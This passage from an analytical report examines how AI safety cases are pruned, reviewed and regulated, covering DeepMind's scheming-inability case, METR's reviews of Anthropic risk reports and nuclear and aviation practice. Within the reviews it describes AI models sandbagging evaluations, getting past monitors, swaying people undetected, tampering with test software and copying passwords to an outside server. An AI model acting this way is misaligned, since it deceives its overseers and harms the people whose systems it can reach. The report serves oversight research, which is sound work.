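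A matching figure can also hide a change in severity. There are two ways for S to be false in the full network. The threat list may be incomplete, which has a probability of 0.03, or the list may be complete but the model dangerous and the safeguards inadequate, which has a probability of 0.019. Suppose that an unlisted threat would cause $1 billion of damage, because nobody had prepared for it, and a listed one would cause $10 million. If harm always followed when S was false, the expected loss would be

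0.03 × $1 billion + 0.019 × $10 million ≈ $30 million

Another acceptable reduced argument assumes that the list is complete and ignores the second test. Its confidence is 0.967, a little higher than the full argument's, and its expected loss is

0.033 × $10 million ≈ $0.33 million

The estimate has fallen by a factor of about ninety, with confidence still in the target range. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guards against a similar mistake by telling inspectors that meeting a probability target is not enough to show that a plant has practically eliminated the possibility of a large release of radioactivity. The operator must also justify its claims about the equipment and people involved.

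A reduced argument can also hide the effect of later changes. Suppose users develop better scaffolding after the release, and the assessor lowers the prior for H from 0.9 to 0.6 because the original testers got less out of the model than users now can. P(S) falls to 0.914 in the full argument, below the threshold, but stays at 0.952 in the reduced argument, which omits H. Pruning depends on the numbers at the time, so a developer would have to repeat it after every significant change to the model or the way people use it. ONR expects safety cases to be living documents, but a reduced case is hard to keep up to date when it leaves out the premise that has changed.

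Finally, the full argument gives a reader more chances to notice doubts that were never in the network and so appear in neither version. Suppose the full case mentions, in its discussion of elicitation, that testers gave the model ten attempts at each task. A reader who knows about cyberattacks might ask what happens if an attacker makes ten thousand. The network has no node for that question, so no calculation on it could put a value on the passage that prompted it.

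### When the developer chooses what to show

The cyber network has eight acceptable reduced arguments, four of which assume H. A developer who is free to choose among the eight will probably not choose at random. If it prefers the highest confidence, it will submit one of the four that assume H, with a confidence of 0.968.

*Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks* (Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck) gives an example of how much leaving out evidence can matter. A conference chair wants to accept only papers that are at least 60% likely to be of high quality. When the chair reads both of a paper's reviews, it meets that standard only if both are positive. The example's probabilities imply that one paper in ten gets a negative first review and a positive second one. A chair who read both reviews would correctly calculate a 36% chance that such a paper was of high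 quality and reject it. If the author could submit only the second review, the chair would calculate 60%, also correctly, and accept it.

A regulator who knows that the developer chose what to leave out should treat that choice as evidence and be more suspicious, as a chair should be if the author picked the review. Suppose developers who know their elicitation failed always submit one of the four arguments that assume H, and other developers choose at random among all eight. A regulator who receives one of the four should lower the probability of H from 0.82 to 0.69, and P(S) to 0.939. If developers with good elicitation assumed H only a quarter of the time, P(S) would be 0.923 and the regulator should refuse.

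A reduced argument can also hide a bad result. Suppose the regulator receives an argument with one passed test and a confidence of 0.938. If the model also passed the second test, the full network gives a confidence of 0.951, and omitting that test was within the rules. If the model failed it, the full network gives 0.845, and omitting it broke the rules. The regulator receives the same reduced argument in both cases, so the target range constrains the developer only if someone else can check the full network.

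A reduced argument can hide problems even when nobody is being dishonest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" only for an argument about why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the resulting objection that people who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and tend to ignore evidence against it. The paper accepts that a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe.

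Other defenders of the method take confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it a credible objection, though they dismiss some others as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers always write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that producing an unbiased case is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

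The reader may come to share the bias. In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety Mailing List about a New York Times article, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer from the same bias. One plausible answer is that these engineers check designs against fixed rules, whereas the author of a safety case also chooses the argument.

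Pruning to a target range makes the problem worse because the search starts from the conclusion. Even an unbiased computer program running this search would still select an argument for its agreement with that conclusion.

One response, suggested by Clymer and colleagues, is for regulators to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases. This is a fair correction of the history, but it is weak evidence about whether a written argument against release would help an AI regulator.

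### Long safety cases hide things too

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed this danger. The manufacturer had finished the safety case the year before the fire. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

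Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reported that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel ran close to very hot pipes. The aircraft's crews and engineers took no part in preparing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

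Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general were too long, sometimes because consultants wanted to justify their invoices or give the report a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some GSN diagrams were yards long, and he warned that complexity brings a false sense of comfort. He wanted succinct safety cases with their workings visible on the outside, like the pipes and escalators of the Pompidou Centre in Paris. He also quoted Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, who thought a safety case need only refer to the methods used and to where the details could be found.

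This is a strong argument for shorter cases. A single page stating that 40% of the risks were still open would have been more useful to the officials than the volumes they accepted. A reader can question every premise when there are only five, but may skim five hundred and could easily miss the 18% doubt about H if it appeared on page 340.

Length was only part of the problem. *The Nimrod Review* found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The same people, making the same assumption, would probably have left the same hazard out of a short case.

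Haddon-Cave's idea of brevity also differs from pruning, because he would cut minor hazards so that the major ones stand out. A developer who prunes to a target range cuts whatever has little effect on the confidence figure, which can include a catastrophic hazard with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

British military aviation now separates two documents that pruning the argument would merge. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole argument and its evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises both at a particular time. A reader who doubts a statement in the report can look it up in the case. But according to the manual, too many cases still store evidence without clearly connecting it to the claim, so the reader may not find much there.

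A reduced argument can mislead even when it refers the reader to the details. Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly about diagrams that present all identified hazards as acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to a hazard log, where the details are more complicated. A developer does something similar when it replaces a doubtful premise with an assumption.

### Do the obvious remedies work?

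The easiest remedy is to list everything that the developer removed. For the reduced argument at 0.952, the list would record that adequate elicitation was assumed and the second test was ignored. Anyone who later heard about the broken tool could then see that it mattered. ONR goes further and asks operators to identify their key assumptions, explain the basis for each and show how sensitive the case is to them. It also wants weaknesses set out openly, for example in the summary or main conclusions.

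A bare list of removed premises becomes less useful as it grows. In the argument with 100 necessary premises, each with a confidence of 99.95%, a developer could remove 39, leaving a list of 39 entries that look equally unimportant. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard record for each doubt, covering who raised it, why the developer accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains and what would reopen the question. These records would make the list far more informative, but Gohar and colleagues have so far tried the format on only two systems.

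A second remedy is to report, for each removed premise, the probability that it is false and what confidence would be if it were. For H, the entry would be "0.873, with a probability of 18%", which is enough for a regulator to see that the approval could be reversed. The developer has to calculate each entry in the full network.

Reporting failures one at a time works well for H but less well elsewhere. It misses combinations such as failed elicitation with failed safeguards, which together lower confidence to 0.485. The number of pairs rises from ten for five premises to 68,265 for a case with 370 nodes. In the argument with 100 necessary premises, the failure of any one takes confidence to zero, so all 39 entries would be the same. Reporting the chance that at least one of the 39 is false, about 1.9%, would be more useful there.

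The most direct way to deal with selection is to let the reviewer choose which premises to leave out. The developer would build the full network and send the reviewer a list of its premises. A developer could then no longer steer attention away from elicitation by trying H first, though the reviewer still couldn't ask to keep a premise that the developer never wrote down. The argument would also be longer. A sceptical reviewer of the cyber case might insist on keeping H, the safeguards and the threat list. The argument could then lose only one of the two tests and keep confidence in range, with P(S) at 0.938.

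Software could help the reviewer choose. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) judges a simplified network by how often its decisions agree with those of the full one. Choi and colleagues use a similar standard to pick which facts to look at within a budget. In their conference example, an area chair summarises two reviews of each paper. A decision based on the summary agrees with the fully informed decision on 92% of papers, compared with 90% for a decision based on the second review, even though that review contains the most information about a paper's quality.

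In the cyber network, the same standard oddly favors investigating nothing over investigating elicitation alone. Suppose full information means knowing whether elicitation was adequate and whether the safeguards work. A regulator who approved without investigating either would make the fully informed decision 96.4% of the time. One who investigated only the elicitation, and refused if it had failed, would do so 85.6% of the time, because most of those refusals would be unnecessary. But the standard counts an unnecessary refusal as being just as bad as a wrong approval, and the first regulator's errors, 3.6% of cases, are all approvals where confidence would be 0.485 with full information.

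## What have outside reviewers needed in order to find faults?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is the most detailed record of how outsiders examine an AI safety case. It describes each step the reviewers took, the faults they found and the information they lacked. Google DeepMind's case is an argument tree without probabilities, and nobody has pruned it, so the review is only indirect evidence about reduced arguments. But it shows where the faults were, and therefore what a developer would have had to leave in a reduced version for a reader to find them.

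### Six reviewers and a published paper

DeepMind's top-level claim was that its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning if it had aims that its developer did not intend. In the first branch of the argument, DeepMind argues that causing severe harm would require both top human-level stealth and situational awareness. This depends on a comparison with employees. If people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, an AI system under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so. In the second branch, DeepMind argues that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

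Each of the six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. Between them they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Before they started, DeepMind clarified its top-level claim, and near the end it had a chance to comment on a draft. The team otherwise relied on published documents.

After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, built its own model of the system and worked out several ways such a system could cause severe harm. Finally, it weighed the test results, looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premises and wrote arguments against the case.

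Taken together, the reviewers had already found many of the faults listed in the final review during those first solitary readings. Those with more experience of AI and safety work found more of them. The reviewers think that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing information that DeepMind may already have had.

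### What they found

DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". In another paper, the company had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not assess a claim without a threshold, so they set their own at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also could not tell what system the claim covered. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the language model together with its tools, memory and monitoring. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. The other ten could make up for abilities the language model lacks. A prompt might include facts about the deployment that the language model could not have worked out, and the surrounding software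 might link harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence that no monitor would flag.

The deployment was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that its case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products such as Android and Search.

The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more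 than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change that got through the usual checks without any stealth.

Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike outage alone is enough to refute DeepMind's premise, because the premise allows no exceptions and a saboteur with the same access could have caused the same outage and passed it off as a mistake.

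The reviewers also objected to DeepMind's claim, in the second branch, that the model would be safe if it lacked either stealth or situational awareness. A stealthy model without situational awareness could still cause harm if someone gave it the facts it needed, and an aware model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. If an assessor were 90% confident that the model lacked each ability, and the two doubts were independent, confidence that the model met the requirement would be 99% under DeepMind's rule and 81% under the reviewers'.

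The doubts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) could fail both sets. The reviewers list sandbagging twice, once under each branch. In a Bayesian network, it would be one node with arrows to both sets of tests, like the premise about capability elicitation in the cyber network.

### How strong was the evidence?

Two of the reviewers weighed the test results with the method from Assurance 2.0. They reported their judgements on a five-level scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

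| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The safety case depends on the second and fourth claims. DeepMind's stealth tests included two informative ones, in which the model had to cover its tracks or get past a monitoring system. But nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven. A model that understood its situation well could also fail these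 tests because it was bad at using tools.

The reviewers gave no point probabilities because they thought the likelihoods were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. A more precise calculation also would not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The two who did the weighing found it valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend trying it if there is time.

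Even the reviewers' verbal judgements were somewhat inconsistent. In one appendix, they treat two of the stealth tests as providing almost no evidence about stealth, and in another they count the same two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. This is a serious problem for pruning to a target range, which depends on precise probabilities. The team included Robin Bloomfield, who helped to develop the method, so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain the lack of numbers.

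### Counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. Unlike a risk case, a counter-case does not have to show that the system is dangerous.

In the first, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked the two abilities. The argument has six parts, and they considered any one of them sufficient if it was strong enough. One part is that DeepMind had acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging but did nothing to rule it out. Another is that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around 1 in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside.

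The second counter-case concerns human oversight. AI agents work faster than employees and produce more than people can check, and many copies of one model may fail in the same way. DeepMind's own tests had shown that models could sway people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time.

In the third, the reviewers argued that tests of the model are not enough without evidence about the company. DeepMind would also have to show that it deploys the version it tested, that the model has not tampered with the testing software, and that someone has the authority to resist commercial pressure.

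If the standard of 1 in a billion applies, every AI safety case that relies mainly on behavioural tests will fail, however well it is written. That may be correct, but it is an objection to the whole approach, so it would not help a regulator tell a good case from a bad one. The complaint about sandbagging is more useful because a developer could respond to it.

### Would a reduced argument have kept what they used?

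We have to infer what reviewers needed in order to find faults, because DeepMind's safety case has no reduced version. The answer differs for the material DeepMind published, the material it left out, and the analysis reviewers should do themselves.

The reviewers used material in DeepMind's published argument: its claims, the links between them, its descriptions of the tests, the sources it cited and its own list of doubts. One appendix to the review lists 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted. The reviewers also followed up citations and found that one paper, which DeepMind cited to show that severe harm requires situational awareness, also discusses alignment failures that don't require it.

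Pruning could have removed much of this, including the premise about human oversight. If DeepMind had been 99% confident in this premise, assuming it was true would have changed confidence in the top-level claim by at most one percentage point, well within a target range like the one in the cyber example. DeepMind could then have left out the premise the reviewers objected to most strongly. Pruning uses the developer's probabilities, so it tends to remove the necessary premises that the developer considers settled, and an outside reviewer is most useful when one of those premises is wrong.

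Shortening the argument might have done less harm in the case of the eleven awareness tests. Nine of them were similar, and if DeepMind had left out most of those, a reader who saw only the remaining three tests might have had a more accurate impression of the evidence. But the reader would still need to know whether DeepMind had treated all eleven as independent when it calculated its confidence.

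DeepMind's published safety case gave no definition of severe harm, no model of the system, no clear account of the deployment, no target for acceptable risk and no confidence figure. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but named no measurable sign that would show it had stopped holding. Pruning did not cause these gaps, and the reviewers could report them as faults in the public case because they had the whole paper, DeepMind's safety framework and the model's published description. If reviewers saw only a reduced argument, they would have to ask whether the developer had never done the missing work or had cut the result.

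Much of this material, such as definitions and descriptions of the deployment, is also neither true nor false, so it can't be assigned a probability. A rule about confidence therefore gives the developer no reason to keep it, and a regulator that accepts reduced arguments would have to require it separately.

The reviewers recommend that, before seeing the developer's answers, outsiders form their own view of how the system could cause harm, how much rigour the decision demands and which parts of the case are weakest. Otherwise they may consider only the threats the developer thought of.

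One of the reviewers' scenarios supports this advice. A safety researcher tests an agent using a privileged account with unrestricted internet access, and the agent copies passwords to an outside server. The reviewers judged that the agent would need neither stealth nor situational awareness to do this, so it could happen even if all of DeepMind's test results were right.

A reduced argument would be enough for this stage if it described the system and its deployment. It might even be better, since the reviewers would have seen less of the developer's reasoning. They would need the full argument afterwards to compare their analysis with the developer's. If the developer had cut every threat that barely affected its confidence figure, the reviewers could not tell whether it had considered a missing threat or overlooked it.

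The reviewers recommend that developers provide more than the argument, including the prompts and tools used in each test, the reason for each pass mark, representative records of what the model did and, where possible, a chance for reviewers to run the tests themselves. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers if possible. Some of the reviewers' other complaints are about DeepMind's use of the notation, and reviewers using another method might not have raised them.

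### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has had much more access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which, like safety cases, set out claims and evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has nearly sixty pages on misalignment, excluding that section's appendix. One of its claims is that severe misalignment of a pervasive and unknown kind is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this, but each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion can be sound if the four lines of evidence are reasonably independent, but a reader who saw only the conclusion could not check whether they are.

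Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) read drafts of the report with and without redactions, then obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. This led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review. METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance.

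In early 2026, METR reviewed two versions, dated three weeks apart, of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

METR then examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its staff saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. By comparison, the reviewers of DeepMind's case received one clarification at the start. METR published its original review alongside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). This gives readers some record of what changed during the review,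 which is close to Gohar and colleagues' request that developers preserve each challenge and the response to it.

Reviewers' access has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section of the August 2026 report using only the internal version, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

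METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, or about six person-months of work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

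This access led METR to disagree with part of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had withheld from the public most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence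 that METR itself said could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Companies have not always had to accept such disclosure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, noted a redaction only if METR thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and omitted other supporting details without a note.

The August report also gives a real example of what a shorter version can lose. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares its public and private wording. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one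 of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement agreed with the central estimate, so reviewers who checked only the headline figure would have found nothing wrong. But the statement omitted how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about whether the true figure was above or below it.

Some faults do not appear in any document. METR's *Updates* describe how a staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and the research group Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with a similar result. A reviewer reading a claim that "monitoring would catch the agent" could have asked for evidence, but would probably not have found these vulnerabilities by reading.

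### Checking that the decision-maker understands the case

A regulator or executive may approve a system based on a sound argument they have not understood. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed assessing the decision-maker's understanding alongside the safety case, using two documents.

The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It must show that the argument is coherent, that it rests on evidence, and that it is consistent with outside sources, or explain why it is not. It also lists the argument's simplifications and justifies each as "true enough" for the decision. The proposal calls these simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", drawing on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

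The second is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make this particular decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and how it has been framed. The decision-maker should be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise their view. They also record what they do not understand and whether it matters.

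A reduced argument is a simplification of this kind. The short cyber argument, which omits the doubt about elicitation, may be true enough for a decision based on today's evidence. But an examiner could ask the decision-maker what confidence would be if the elicitation had failed, and only someone who had read the full argument could work that out.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the fictional company RobotCorp and on the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether the tests are practical or whether people who pass them make better decisions. An obvious experiment would give some assessors the full argument and others a reduced one, and ask both groups the same questions.

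Until someone runs that experiment, any comparison of the two forms has to combine what reviewers did with full or nearly full arguments and what can be inferred about reduced ones:

| Reviewer's task | With the full argument | With a reduced argument |
|---|---|---|
| Identify possible threats independently | Possible if reviewers put off reading the developer's analysis | Possible if it describes the system and deployment, with less risk of copying the developer |
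| Challenge a premise that the developer considers settled | Possible, as with human oversight in DeepMind's case | Possible only if the developer kept or listed the premise |
| Check the logic | Possible for every step | Possible only for the steps that remain |
| Notice that several tests measure the same thing | Possible if the developer describes the tests | Difficult if the developer removed the similar tests or their shared assumption |
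| Interpret a gap | The developer has not supplied the material | The developer may have cut the material or never produced it |
| Predict the effect of new evidence | Possible for any premise in the argument | Possible only for premises that remain |
| Find flaws in the safeguards themselves | Requires hands-on testing as well | Requires hands-on testing as well |
| Finish quickly | Difficult: DeepMind's case took about four person-months | Probably easier, but nobody has measured the saving |

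## How do regulators choose what to read, and what can they demand of AI developers?

Britain's nuclear inspectors seldom read a whole safety case. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) advises inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to read a sample and to spend most of their time where a mistake would be serious. As with pruning, the inspector reads only part of the argument, but here the inspector chooses the part and can ask for more if a doubt comes up. ONR's guide to safety cases recognises that an operator may submit only some of its documents. Inspectors can still follow the references in those documents to the underlying evidence.

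### How nuclear inspectors pick their samples

An inspector first decides whether to assess a submission at all, usually based on how much it matters for safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires national regulators to take a "graded approach", matching the depth of their review to the radiation risk. ONR tells inspectors that persistent shortcomings in a company's past safety cases should also influence how widely and deeply they inspect.

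Before reading much of the submission, the inspector works out what it ought to cover. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's Gemini case recommended the same order. Comparing the submission with these expectations reveals assumptions the operator never stated and topics it left out. Dallas warns that omissions are often the most serious shortcomings.

The inspector then reads the highest-level claims and arguments broadly, and takes most detailed samples from areas that are significant, novel or very uncertain, with a few from less important areas. Dallas recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector follows one narrow matter through several levels of references to its technical basis. Three or four samples are usually enough for an inspection. If time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples but examine each just as thoroughly.

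A slice through the cyber network might start at the claim that the model cannot materially help an attacker (A), pass through the first test to the prompts and tools the testers used, and end at the premise that capability elicitation was adequate (H). H also affects the second test, so an inspector who found a flaw in H would have found a problem with both tests by examining only one. A narrow sample can reveal a weakness that affects many parts of the argument, but it can easily miss one that affects a single part.

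The published safety cases that Diemert and Weber collected contain 110 pieces of evidence on average. If an inspector picked four of the 110 at random, the chance of including at least one flawed piece would be as follows:

| Flawed pieces out of 110 | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 11 | 35% |
| 55 | 94% |

A small random sample of a safety case would probably reveal widespread sloppy work but miss a single fatal error. Regulators therefore have good reason to sample the significant and uncertain premises instead.

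The inspector should normally choose the samples. If the operator has to choose them for some overriding reason, the inspector must make sure that the operator cannot pick favourable ones. Inspectors also compare the documents with the plant, because a safety case sometimes describes a condition that the plant has not reached. ONR also samples at every stage of these inspections.

Dallas also explains when an inspector may accept a spoken assurance without supporting evidence. One acceptable ground is that the case would hold without it, and it only adds comfort or margin. This is the closest that ONR's guidance comes to pruning. An assurance about the second test in the cyber network would qualify, because confidence in the top-level claim is still 0.938 without that test. An assurance that elicitation was adequate would not, because both tests depend on adequate elicitation. If a matter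 is central to the case, the inspector must insist on evidence. When the inspector accepts an assurance, the record names the person who gave it.

### What happens when a sample fails

Dallas tells inspectors to pursue any weakness they find, because it is most unlikely to be an isolated case. They will probably need more samples to see how far the problem extends, but they have to check the new ones only for that weakness. When the assessment is complete, the inspector gives the submission a rating:

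| Rating | Typical finding | ONR's response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Minor shortfalls at most | Recommend permission |
| Amber | A significant shortfall against good practice, or systematic failures in the case | Seek improvement and consider withholding permission |
| Red | Major failure to meet standards needed for safety | Demand improvement and withhold permission |

If a red-rated case was meant to justify keeping a plant running, ONR can order the operator to shut it down.

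The rating applies to the submission as the operator formally delivered it. If inspectors find serious faults and the operator fixes them, ONR may grant permission, but the fixes do not raise the rating. ONR then follows up on why the operator's own checks missed the faults. This rule seems useful for AI too. For example, METR's comments led Anthropic to revise its pilot sabotage report, and someone who read only the final version could not judge how well the company had checked its first draft.

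Inspectors can also reject a submission because it is poorly structured or too thin. Dallas warns them about documents with vast amounts of evidence and little argument, or the reverse.

### When the company inspects itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its design review to some employees of aircraft manufacturers, who check designs against its rules and issue certain approvals on its behalf. These engineers know the product well, and the FAA would need a far larger staff without them, but the company whose designs they check pays their salaries.

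The risks became clear when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a wrong reading. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

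Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and correct it within seconds. Pruning might well have removed a premise like this, because the company considered it settled. In 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain decisions about critical design features until the FAA itself had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA can still delegate a great deal.

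### What the law gives AI regulators

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) lists the Office's powers to demand documents from a developer (Article 91), run its own evaluations of a model (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). One ground for an evaluation is that the documents were not enough to judge compliance. Corrective measures can go as far as taking a model off the market.

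Most developers use a voluntary code of practice as their route to compliance. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on each covered model. In the report, the company must justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The content is close to that of a safety case, although the developer doesn't have to draw an argument tree or state its confidence. The public may get only a summary of the report.

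Martino Lena objects that the code leaves developers to decide what counts as an adequate justification. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, the model sometimes refused a task, which could mean that it was unable to do the task or merely unwilling. OpenAI took the cautious option and counted refusals as successes, meaning evidence that the model was capable. If OpenAI had counted them as failures, a dangerous model could have passed the tests by refusing tasks, and the probability of it passing would have been higher than 0.10 even if elicitation had been good in every other respect.

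Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices. Each developer would then have to state what it chose at each point and explain why, but could still choose freely. The list would also help inspectors pick samples, because they could compare how several companies handled the same step.

California relies more on publication. SB 53, which FPF's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, requires advanced developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports. It also creates a way to report critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections. A framework explains how a company will assess and manage risks in general, but it does not argue that a particular model is safe. A reader could therefore know the framework in detail and still be unable to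 check the company's latest release decision.

Companies may redact what they publish under SB 53, for example to protect trade secrets or security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Officials therefore know roughly what is missing and that a full version exists. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

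A year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) took a more favourable but compatible view in *Trust but Verify*, calling SB 53 a critical first step. Under a trust-but-verify approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. They think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. So far, then, the state has done better at arranging disclosure than at checking what companies disclose.

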